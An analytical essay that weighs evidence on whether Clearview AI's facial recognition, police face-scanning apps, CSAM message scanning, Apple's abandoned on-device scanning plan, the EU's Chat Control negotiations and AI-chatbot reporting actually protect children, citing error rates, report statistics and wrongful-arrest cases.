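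Hoan Ton-That, a software developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, began the business in 2017 under the name Smartcheckr. A contractor offered the company's services, including "extreme opposition research", to a white nationalist running for Congress. Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that nobody had authorised the offer and that the technology it described did not exist. In 2018 he applied to a programme for retail start-ups. The company also pitched to banks, property firms and shops, and some wealthy investors had the app on their phones before most police officers had heard of it.

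The Indiana State Police became Clearview AI's first paying customer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement*. Officers had tried the app on a bystander's video of a shooting and identified the gunman within 20 minutes. An older system that searched mug shots would not have found him, because he had none.

### The rice cookers

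Clearview's early marketing emphasized terrorism. In November 2019 it emailed police across the United States under the subject line "How a Terrorism Suspect Was Instantly Identified With Clearview". The suspect was a man who had allegedly left rice cookers made to look like bombs in a New York subway station that August. Clearview said its software had taken less than five seconds to link his photo to an online profile with his name.

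The New York Police Department (NYPD) told BuzzFeed News that it had not used Clearview to identify the man. Its officers had compared a still from a surveillance video with the department's own arrest photos. Ton-That replied that "multiple agencies" had used Clearview in the case. After the state police's New York City branch and the transit authority denied this, he said he had meant a federal agency but did not name it.

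Clearview probably made almost no difference in this case, because the NYPD had identified the man without it. A federal agency may well have run the photo through Clearview too. The case is better evidence for facial recognition in general, because police found the suspect by running a face search on a database of people they had already arrested.

Clearview also took credit for solving an assault outside a Brooklyn bar and a groping on the subway. The NYPD denied that too. Ton-That said the company had run newspaper photos of the suspects as a test and sent the names to a public tip line without mentioning Clearview.

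### Free trials

Clearview's most effective early sales tool was a free trial for anyone with a police email address, according to a *New York Times Magazine* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora's Box Has Been Opened. Now What?*. The paid version was also cheap. Atlanta's police bought three one-year licences for $6,000, while rival bidders wanted $42,000 or more.

A 2021 BuzzFeed News analysis found that people at 1,803 public agencies had run almost 340,000 Clearview searches by February 2020. The data came from an anonymous source. When asked, 337 of the agencies confirmed use and 210 denied it. Those that confirmed it include some of the 69 agencies that first said no and then discovered that their staff had signed up. Clearview had told officers to "run wild" and try the app on friends and family, so the total mixes investigations with tests, and nobody recorded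 how many of each. Clearview did not require a case number for each search until 2021.

Some police forces did use Clearview for the crimes featured in its marketing. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, said they mostly used it for serious cases such as human trafficking and shootings, and ICE and a Wisconsin department confirmed using it in child exploitation cases. But an officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches and knew of no resulting arrests. A lieutenant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, could not recall a case in which Clearview had been the "lynchpin", because security camera footage was usually too blurred.

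Fort Wayne's police had more success identifying alleged rioters at a Black Lives Matter protest in May 2020, because many people had photographed it. Ton-That said police forces had also used the software to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Identifying rioters is ordinary police work, whatever their politics, but photos of a protest usually show peaceful people too.

### "Our mission is to protect children"

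Clearview took an early interest in child protection. In March 2019 Ton-That put Thorn, a charity that builds technology against child sexual abuse, in touch with an NYPD lieutenant who could describe how he had used the software. *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit*, published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, quotes a source close to Thorn as saying that the introduction "went nowhere" because of concerns about how the technology was being used. According to a former associate, Ton-That had also discussed an investment with Thorn's co-founder, the actor Ashton Kutcher, so the company may have wanted Kutcher's money as much as the charity's approval.

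*The New York Times* revealed Clearview's existence in January 2020, and the company faced much criticism. Three weeks later, the newspaper's article *Clearview's Facial Recognition App Is Identifying Child Victims of Abuse* (Hill and Dance, 2020) reported that police in the United States and Canada were using the app to identify abused children, and called this "a powerful use case".

In December 2023, Ton-That responded to a complaint that Clearview was collecting photos of children by saying, "Our mission is to protect children," according to Biometric Update's *California watchdog has strong words for Clearview but CEO says they're mistaken*. Clearview relies on those same photos to identify abused children. It can do so because it has copied pictures of millions of other children, whose parents never agreed to it.

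Consumer Watchdog, the Californian group that had complained, answered that Clearview had been "backed into that corner" by public outcry and lawsuits. One lawsuit ended in a 2022 settlement that stopped Clearview from selling the database to most private companies in the United States. The group is right that Clearview did not begin as a child protection company, but the approach to Thorn came ten months before the outcry, and investigators were using the app in abuse cases by the middle of 2019. Child protection was probably one of several uses Clearview was trying to sell, and became the main one it promoted in public after the others had caused trouble. The pitch still changed with the audience. When Ton-That wrote to Ukraine's government in March 2022 to offer the software, he listed "Identifying Infiltrators" as the first use.

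### How face searches find abused children

Investigators with child abuse images often have a clear view of a child's face but don't know who or where the child is. Mug shots don't help them find out. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who revealed Clearview's existence, told Apple News that the company's database was one of the first big ones to include children's faces. An investigator can crop the face from an abuse image, search for it, and perhaps find a school or family page that gives a name or a town.

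The search can also find the abuser. Hill (2021) describes a case from May 2019, when a Homeland Security agent received photos that Yahoo had found in a Syrian user's account. They seemed to show the abuse of a young girl, and one included a man's face. The agent sent the face to child-crime investigators around the country, and one in New York ran it through Clearview. It matched a man at a trade stand in the background of a stranger's Instagram photo, taken at a bodybuilding show in Las Vegas. Agents traced him through the company that ran the stand, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison. An older kind of search would probably not have found him, since he had not posted the picture himself and his name was not on it.

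In Indiana, police used Clearview to identify 14 of the 21 victims in one offender's images, according to Biometric Update's *Victim identification officer says Clearview facial recognition biggest breakthrough*. The police already had the offender, so the identifications mainly helped the victims take part in the case, because police could ask them whether they wanted to make statements. A Canadian officer who specialised in identifying victims called Clearview "the biggest breakthrough in the last decade". The officer was not authorised to speak publicly, so was not promoting the product on anyone's behalf.

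The largest reported success came in the summer of 2023. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of ICE that investigates crime, brought together specialists from the United States and 13 other countries for three weeks to review old abuse files in which the child was still unidentified. ICE's *HSI, partners launch first US-based international victim identification surge* (2023) reported 311 "probable identifications" of unknown victims, 14 "positive contacts" and several confirmed rescues from active abuse. It gave no separate number for abusers but said arrests had begun in the United States and Canada.

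In that announcement, ICE credited "sophisticated investigative techniques" and did not mention facial recognition. But its officials told NBC News that new facial recognition and AI tools had produced fresh leads in cases where the material had existed for years, according to Click2Houston's *311 child victims of sexual exploitation identified in cold cases* (2023). *Forbes* reported that the team had used Clearview and other tools to scan millions of images and videos, according to Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security is using Clearview AI to crack pedophile cold cases*. The Department of Homeland Security did not disclose which technology it had used, according to ID Tech Wire's *DHS Using AI Tools to Find Clues in Child Abuse Cold Cases* (2023).

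Nobody has published how many of the 311 identifications depended on a face search. There is good reason to think many did, because these were cold cases. Investigators had already tried other methods and failed, so the usual objection that they would have found the child anyway is much weaker. But some of the world's best specialists also spent three weeks on the files during the operation, and they would probably have solved some of the cases without new software.

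It is less clear how many children the operation protected. A probable identification is a lead that someone still has to confirm, and a child in an old photo may now be an adult. HSI's second operation, in early 2024, identified fewer victims but with more certainty. It positively identified 19 and rescued 8 of them from active abuse (ICE's *HSI, partners conduct US-based international victim identification surge*). After a third operation in 2025, ICE (2025) put the total at more than 450 victims and said the first two operations had led to the "identification and rescue" of over 300 children. The original announcements had claimed only "several" rescues from the first operation and 8 from the second. Investigators may have confirmed most of the probable identifications since then, but ICE did not explain how they had become rescues.

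Clearview has also taken part in operations directly. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) ran one with the company in Ecuador in March 2024 and reported 110 victims identified, 51 children rescued and 8 arrests in five days (ICMEC, 2024). In October 2026 the company announced that an operation on Long Island, New York, had located 34 missing children and teenagers (Clearview AI, *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location*, 2026). The Long Island figure is weaker evidence of what the software contributed, because most missing teenagers have run away and many of them turn up without a face search.

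This evidence is much better than what Clearview had for its terrorism story. Investigators from different agencies describe the same benefit and can explain why older methods fail, and at least some of the children were still being abused when officers reached them.

### What the Canadian police searched for

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 for its child exploitation centre. Carney (2021), in *RCMP Fails to Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition*, quotes the internal funding request on what would happen if managers refused: "Children will continue to be abused and exploited online." According to the same request, the software would go on the servers of a branch whose other teams dealt with missing persons, criminal profiling and lie detection.

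In January 2020, Canada's privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) whether it used Clearview's facial recognition app, and the force said no. A month later someone stole Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP. The force then admitted using the app, but said it did so mainly to identify and rescue abused children. Its officers had two paid accounts and had also opened 17 free trial accounts.

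Therrien's investigators asked both the RCMP and Clearview how many searches the force had made, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) gives both answers. The RCMP reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to look for a known suspect who was evading the police, and 45 to test the software on officers, other volunteers or objects. Clearview's log showed 521 searches, of which only 33 came from accounts labelled for victim identification and 488 came from accounts labelled just with the force's name.

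Therrien used these figures to link about 6 per cent of the searches to identifying victims. He accepted that the RCMP had accounted for roughly another 9 per cent, which left about 85 per cent unexplained.

The RCMP replied in its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) that Clearview logged every search, while RCMP officers counted investigative files. A specialist might search for one child many times, using pictures taken at different ages or in different light. This is normal practice, so the real share for child protection could be well above 6 per cent. Therrien agreed that the 521 searches might conceivably all belong to the 78 uses, but said that this possibility did not account for them. The RCMP could still look up its individual searches when it gave him its figures, but it had not looked them up.

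Therrien went too far in suggesting that the missing records pointed to unprofessional use. The force did not require officers to record searches made outside an investigation, and Clearview was encouraging them to play with the app. But managers had approved the purchase to help abused children, and a year and a half later they could not show that most of the searches were related to that purpose. In March 2020, after the publicity, the RCMP restricted the app to identifying abused children and to imminent threats to life. Clearview left Canada that July.

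### Immigration enforcement and protests

ICE paid Clearview $224,000 for licences in August 2020. Ton-That said the customer was HSI, which used the software in its child exploitation unit and in other criminal investigations (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*). Around that time, ICE said it did not "routinely" use facial recognition for civil immigration enforcement. In September 2025, ICE awarded Clearview a $9.2 million contract to help investigate child sexual exploitation and assaults on law enforcement officers (Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*). Investigating assaults on officers is legitimate, but it is a separate purpose from child protection, and it could cover people who clash with immigration agents at protests.

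By then ICE also had its own face search app, Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for the person's identity and any order to deport them. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that agents have stopped people in the street, including American citizens, to scan their faces, and that the app has made mistakes, such as misidentifying one woman twice. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes the technology as a border system turned on migrants, activists and protesters inside the country. Congress had ordered biometric checks on travellers after the September 11 attacks, largely to keep terrorists out.

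Mobile Fortify's purpose is immigration enforcement, which many American voters support, and nobody is promoting it with stories about abused children. Scans could quickly clear people whom agents had stopped by mistake, but errors could put citizens in detention. The government has not published how many scans it has done, how many were wrong or how many people it scanned at protests.

In June 2026, internal documents revealed a plan to give a similar app to local police who help with immigration enforcement. According to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026), the app would go to more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and search about 250 million images. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said the system would keep people's data for 15 years and draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make.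 Two weeks later, NPR reported that some local police already had access (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

Agencies still cite sympathetic cases when making smaller purchases. In 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices some Native American reservations, announced that it wanted six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found from the bureau's records that it had already been using Clearview for months.

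### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police have published far more about their results than American forces have. Live facial recognition scans the face of everyone who walks past a camera and compares it with a watchlist. Officers may stop a person when the system gives an alert. EU law allows this only for a few serious purposes, but in Britain the police decide whom to put on the watchlist, within their own policies.

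London's Metropolitan Police scanned just over 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The cameras produced roughly 2,000 alerts, and officers made 962 arrests. More than a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls, and many of the people arrested were wanted by the courts. The force counted ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces scanned or one in 200 alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people.

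In the force's best-known case, in January 2025, an alert in south London led officers to a registered sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. The girl's mother had not known about his past. Without the camera, the police would probably not have found out about the breach that day, so the benefit was real and possibly very large.

It was also untypical, as most of the arrests were of people wanted for something they had already done. Police might have caught many of them later by knocking on doors, and the published figures do not show how many. Even so, the low number of false alerts shows that a system can scan millions of innocent people without producing many false positives if it gives an alert only when the match is very close. That answers one common objection, but not the objection to the scanning itself. In *Police Use of Face Recognition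 Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) repeats the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate.

British police are expanding their use of facial recognition. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a trial in which 100 officers can run face searches on their phones, and Merseyside Police planned to use live cameras in Liverpool (Crow's Nest, *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…*, 2026).

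### Violent crime and wrongful arrests

There is some evidence that facial recognition reduces serious violence. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that homicide and other serious violence fell where police adopted the technology, with the largest falls in homicide among early adopters. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier study by Johnson and others, which looked at arrests more generally in more than 1,000 cities, had linked facial recognition to wider racial disparities.

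The fall in violence may be partly due to something else. Police forces that bought facial recognition early may also have had more money, better detectives or other new technology, and a statistical comparison can only adjust for differences that someone has measured. The data also end in 2020, when Clearview was new. If the study did find a real effect, it came mostly from searching mug shots and driving licence photos, so it does little to justify a database of the general public's personal photos.

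The risk of false positives grows with the size of the database. If software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10,000 arrest photos will usually produce no wrong matches, but a search of 3 billion photos will produce about 3,000. The right person may still be at the top of the list, if that person is in the database. Clearview nevertheless told police that "you will almost never get a false positive", according to POGO's *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*. In its contracts, however, the company warned that a match should not be the only basis for an arrest.

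Some officers have ignored such warnings. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid over the theft of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The Marshall Project reports that he spent six days in jail, apparently because of a mistaken match by Clearview. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after a face match, and concluded that basic checks, such as asking for an alibi, would have cleared most of them. In November 2026 Crow's Nest reported that a federal judge in Kentucky had refused to shield a detective from a lawsuit for arresting an innocent man solely on a face match.

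Eight is tiny compared with the million or more searches that American police had run on Clearview alone by 2023. But it includes only the people who found out that a face search was involved, and police don't always tell them. A lawyer for a protester arrested in Miami learned about the search from a local television station. In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports or "keep it vague". The colleague suggested writing "through the use of investigative techniques".

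## Does scanning private messages and chatbot conversations protect children?

Scanning leads the police to some abused children and to many people who share abuse images, but no published figures show how many children it protects. Unlike phone-cracking tools and face searches, message scanners exist mainly to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so the share of their use that goes to child protection matters less than how often their results are correct and what happens after a report.

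### From an image to an investigation

A company can scan messages on its own servers only if it can read them. That rules out end-to-end encrypted messages, for which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The scanner computes a digital fingerprint, or "hash", of each image. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also matches cropped, resized or filtered copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, computes perceptual hashes.

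NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, keeps one of the main lists of hashes of known abuse images. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Companies use trained models called classifiers to find new images. Other classifiers look for text patterns that suggest grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them.

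Staff check some or all of what the software flags. US law requires American companies to tell NCMEC about any suspected CSAM they become aware of, though it does not require them to look for it. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and passes the report to the police there. The police have to decide whether the material is illegal in their country, find out who was using the account, and usually search that person's home and devices. They may not learn whether a child is in danger until they do that search.

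### A billion messages

Suppose a classifier checks a billion items, of which 1,000 are illegal. It catches 90 per cent of the illegal items, or 900, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones, or about a million. Only about one flag in 1,100 is therefore correct. If a reviewer took ten seconds over each flag, checking them all would take about 2,800 hours.

Hash matching produces far fewer false positives. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second evaluation of voluntary scanning, puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate in testing at no more than one in 50 billion. At that rate, a scan of a billion items would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing any false match. The table is based on the assumption that half of the 1,000 illegal items are already on the list.

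| | Classifier | Hash matching |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal items found | 900 | About 500 |
| Innocent items flagged | About 1,000,000 | Almost certainly none |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 1,100 | Nearly all |

In practice, hash matching makes more mistakes than that. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged under the EU rules in 2024, or about one in 180. Some errors occur even when the software matches a hash perfectly, because the picture should never have been on the list. But reviewers can easily handle one wrong flag in 180.

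One illegal item in a million is a realistic assumption. Microsoft identified about 26,000 abuse items among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 in a million. The true rate must be somewhat higher, since scanners miss some illegal items. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU that year and found one illegal image.

Thorn, the charity that Clearview once approached, makes a classifier that it says can reach 99 per cent precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 flags are right. The European Commission repeats the claim and says it means a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Both figures can be true only if illegal images are common among those scanned. The classifier in the example also has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If one item in ten were illegal, 99 per cent of its flags would be right, but if only one in a million were illegal,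 fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. Thorn's figure may be accurate for the images it tested, but it is a poor guide to how many flags would be right in a scan of everyone's messages.

Companies can do better than the example. They can set a classifier to flag only the images it scores highest, which reduces false positives but misses more abuse. They can also run it only on accounts already under suspicion, where abuse is more common. Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, said its moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the cases of suspected grooming and new abuse images that its software flagged in 2024, down from 20 per cent in 2023. These are the hardest kinds of abuse to detect. Yubo's figures do not show how much grooming the software missed, and suspending an account does not prove a crime. Even so, nearly nine flags in ten led to action, far more than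 the one in 1,100 in the example.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. The New York Times reported the case in 2022.

The best argument for classifiers is that they may be the only automatic way to find images of a child whose abuse began last week, because those images will not be on any list of known images. A match with a known image can still lead to a child in danger, because some people who collect abuse images also abuse children.

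### What happens to 21 million reports?

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, up from 19.9 million in 2024 but well below the 35.9 million of 2023. The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of children because many of the same files are submitted repeatedly. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

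A report counts as a "referral" if it contains enough for the police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It is "informational" if it contains too little or concerns an image that has gone viral. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025, so about four in five gave the police something to work with. (The two figures add up to more than 21.3 million, probably because some reports went to several countries.)

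A report that the police can act on may still not describe a crime. Germany's federal police found that only about half of the reports they received in 2024 were relevant under German criminal law. Swedish police also say some of the reports they get concern material legal in Sweden.

NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. That is only about one in 400 reports, but it is 145 a day, and the police have the best chance of reaching these children in time. In more than 800 reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child. These figures are not limited to private messages, and they don't show how many children were rescued.

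The police cannot investigate every report they receive. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that officers had set aside, some of them since 2018. If any of those reports concerned a child who was still being abused, that child may have waited up to five years for help. A force with such a backlog might protect more children by hiring investigators than by getting more reports.

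### How many children and how many convictions?

Under the EU's temporary scanning law, each member state had to publish the number of reports its police received, the number of children identified and the number of people convicted. The European Commission collected the results, and they are hard to compare. Some countries sent nothing, and others counted different things. These are the figures for five countries in 2024:

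| Country | Reports | Children identified | Convictions | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 19,344 | 1,779 (in 2023) | Children in all abuse cases, however the case began |
| Netherlands | 70,351 | 359 | 240 | Convictions are rounded and preliminary |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | 14 | Only convictions related to NCMEC reports |
| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | 334 | Only children identified from NCMEC reports |
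| Denmark | 10,918 | 105 | 44 | Some cases are still pending |

The national figures add up to 22,473 identified children, but not all of them were found through scanning. Germany accounts for 86 per cent of the total, and its figure includes children whose abuse had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children whom the police identified because of an NCMEC report, and there were six. At Austria's rate of children identified per report, the 709,000 reports that EU countries recorded in 2024 would have led to about 230 children. That is a very rough estimate, because Austria is small and its rate was two and a half times higher the year before.

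The Commission accepts that nobody can calculate the true total, but it infers that voluntary reporting has helped to identify "a significant number of victims". The Austrian figures alone make this a fair conclusion, although it does not show whether the number is in the hundreds or the thousands.

The Commission also found it impossible to link convictions to reports in the EU as a whole. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures were limited to convictions resulting from NCMEC reports. Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024, about one for every five reports. The other reports were not necessarily mistakes, since one suspect can generate many reports.

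NCMEC's reports about chat, messaging and email services in the EU fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, which NCMEC attributes partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption. If those reports had been leading the police to many children, the number of children identified might have fallen too. Excluding Germany and Malta (Malta changed its data source), it rose from about 2,700 to 3,100. This is weak evidence that the lost reports did not matter, because investigations take time and most of the increase came from Finland.

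The next figures should give more information about how accurate scanning is. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that companies scanning under the EU's current rules must publish their numbers of hits and false positives from February 2027, and that the Commission's evaluation is due a year later. The three national statistics required under the old law did not include how many children the police removed from danger, how many of those children the police would have found without scanning, or how many innocent people they investigated.

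### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Apple tried to design a scanning system that would reveal less about its users than scanning on a server does. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to each photo but could not read the result. Apple could decrypt the matching records only once an account had about 30 of them. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the photos and, if these showed abuse, close the account and tell NCMEC.

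The threshold of 30 matches was a good way to handle the base-rate problem. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches the list by chance. Among people with 10,000 photos each, about one in a hundred would have a false match. If the errors are independent of each other, 30 false matches in one account would probably never happen to anyone. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. However, the system would not report someone with 20 known abuse images, and it would not count new images at all.

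Most critics worried more about what else the system could look for than about errors. Once every iPhone contained a scanner, a government could order Apple to add pictures of a banned flag or a protest poster to the list. Apple said it would refuse, and that it would use only hashes that had each been supplied by at least two child protection organisations under different governments. That rule would have made it hard for one government to add a picture secretly, but it would not have protected against a law that openly required a different list. Hash lists already have a use beyond child protection, since large platforms began sharing hashes of terrorist images and videos a few years before Apple's announcement.

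Researchers soon extracted the hashing software from iPhones and produced pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child protection group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, the same objection critics had raised to its own plan.

### Chat Control

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have gone much further than Apple's plan. The proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", would have let authorities order services to search private messages for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, even on services with end-to-end encryption. Those services would have needed client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages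 in 2023. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped the explicit obligation to scan from their position in November 2025. Opponents quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) feared that the new position would still indirectly pressure services to scan "voluntarily".

In the meantime, companies scanned messages under a temporary law. In December 2020, the EU's privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning. The EU therefore made an exemption that began in August 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. When the Commission asked for another two years, Parliament wanted to allow searches for new images and grooming only after a concrete report about a case (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*). The talks failed, and on 26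 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exemption expired a week later.

The Council of the EU's *Statement of the Council’s reasons* (2026) explains that the Council put the old text forward as a new law because the expired law could not be extended. The Council gave its final approval on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). Companies may now scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt.

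As of early December 2026, the EU has not agreed on a permanent law. A sixth round of talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026), and the next is due on 8 December. Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to look only for known material. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable on the countries' positions. According to the cable, at least nine countries want companies to be allowed to search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary call the detection of grooming a red line.

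Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports a newly leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. If the talks fail again, the temporary law will continue until 2028.

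### Who is right about Chat Control?

Child protection groups think privacy campaigners overlook the harm done by the images themselves. When the temporary law was about to lapse, the Finnish group Protect Children accused the EU of turning its back on "millions of victims and survivors". ECLAG, a coalition of child rights groups, points to the long-term trauma of children who appear in abuse images. A survivor may know that strangers are still sharing pictures taken many years ago. Matching hashes is the only practical way to stop copies on that scale, and it helps the survivor even if the police never arrest anyone. This benefit is the strongest argument for scanning, but counts of arrests and rescues don't measure it. The argument supports matching known images but gives little support to reading text in search of grooming.

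The argument for detecting grooming is about urgency. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement and an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion. In financial sextortion, criminals get a nude picture from a child, usually a teenage boy, and threaten to publish it unless he pays. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after being extorted this way. A hash list would not have helped them, because the pictures were new. Enticement reports more than doubled in a year, partly because a 2024 US law required companies to report enticement, so the increase does not show how much the crime itself grew.

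Some of the evidence cited in the negotiations is weaker. The Spanish representative said civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those were public posts, as most TikTok videos are, finding and removing them did not require scanning private messages.

Cryptographers object most strongly to scanning on the phone. In a 2021 paper cited by the anoni.net community, a group of security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Breyer (2026) says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against scanning the messages of people who are not suspects. Careful criminals can switch to software that does not scan, but careless ones often don't, which is why companies still find so many known images on services that have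 matched hashes for years.

The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2022 that the Commission's proposal could lead to the scanning of almost everyone's communications. They especially criticised using AI to detect new abuse images and grooming, because of its error rates and its need to analyse what people write. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, said that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would not survive in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). A 2014 Court of Justice ruling gives her prediction some support. The court annulled a law on stored phone records that also covered people with no link to any crime, even though the law did not extend to the content of their messages.

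Parliament's approach also has a serious weakness. A judge can approve a search of a suspect's messages only if the police already have a suspect, and they often first notice someone through a match with a known image. Targeted searches would spare innocent people but miss offenders whom nobody has reported. The new proposal to combine voluntary scanning with wider detection orders avoids that problem by no longer limiting detection to suspects. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called the proposal "ridiculous" as a compromise.

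On present evidence, the case for matching known images on unencrypted services is fairly good, because the method makes few mistakes and the images do harm as long as they circulate. The case for running classifiers on everyone's messages depends on error rates that most companies have not published. Meta found far more material in the EU than the other four companies that reported to the Commission. It put its error rate at 0.12 per cent in 2024, but counted only mistakes that users had successfully appealed against. Microsoft said it did not have enough data to calculate a rate.

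### Chatbot conversations

AI companies can usually read what people type into their chatbots, so they can monitor conversations without breaking encryption. OpenAI has said that it reports all the child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, including uploaded files and requests to produce such material, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A request may come from someone who is a danger to children or from someone testing the chatbot's limits, and the company cannot always tell which.

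NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but that total is misleading. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data for training AI models, and these contained nothing that could lead the police to an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 others involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Since 2023, NCMEC has learned of more than 275 identified victims of such images, including children whose existing abuse pictures offenders had altered.

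Several AI companies also sent reports that were hard to use. More than half of the reports from Amazon's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies lacked the information needed to work out where the offence happened. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved considerably in early 2026.

Threats of violence are harder for AI companies to handle than abuse images. There is no list of hashes for a planned shooting, and many people write about killing because they are angry or working on a novel. Companies must therefore rely on classifiers and human judgement, even though real plans for violence are extremely rare. The American law that requires companies to report child exploitation to NCMEC does not cover threats to shoot people, so companies have more freedom to decide when to call the police.

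OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, its systems sent the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account and might tell the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Waiting for an imminent threat protects people who are only venting or writing fiction, but reviewers may ban a dangerous person without telling anyone. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send police to the homes of many more people who never meant any harm.

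## What are AI agents for police sold to do, and what have they achieved?

Companies sell AI agents to police mainly as a way to catch human traffickers, terrorists and people who abuse children. Reported results range from no known arrests for one product to 16 newly found victims in a single case for another. The sellers and their customers reported the most impressive results, and they have little reason to publicise failures.

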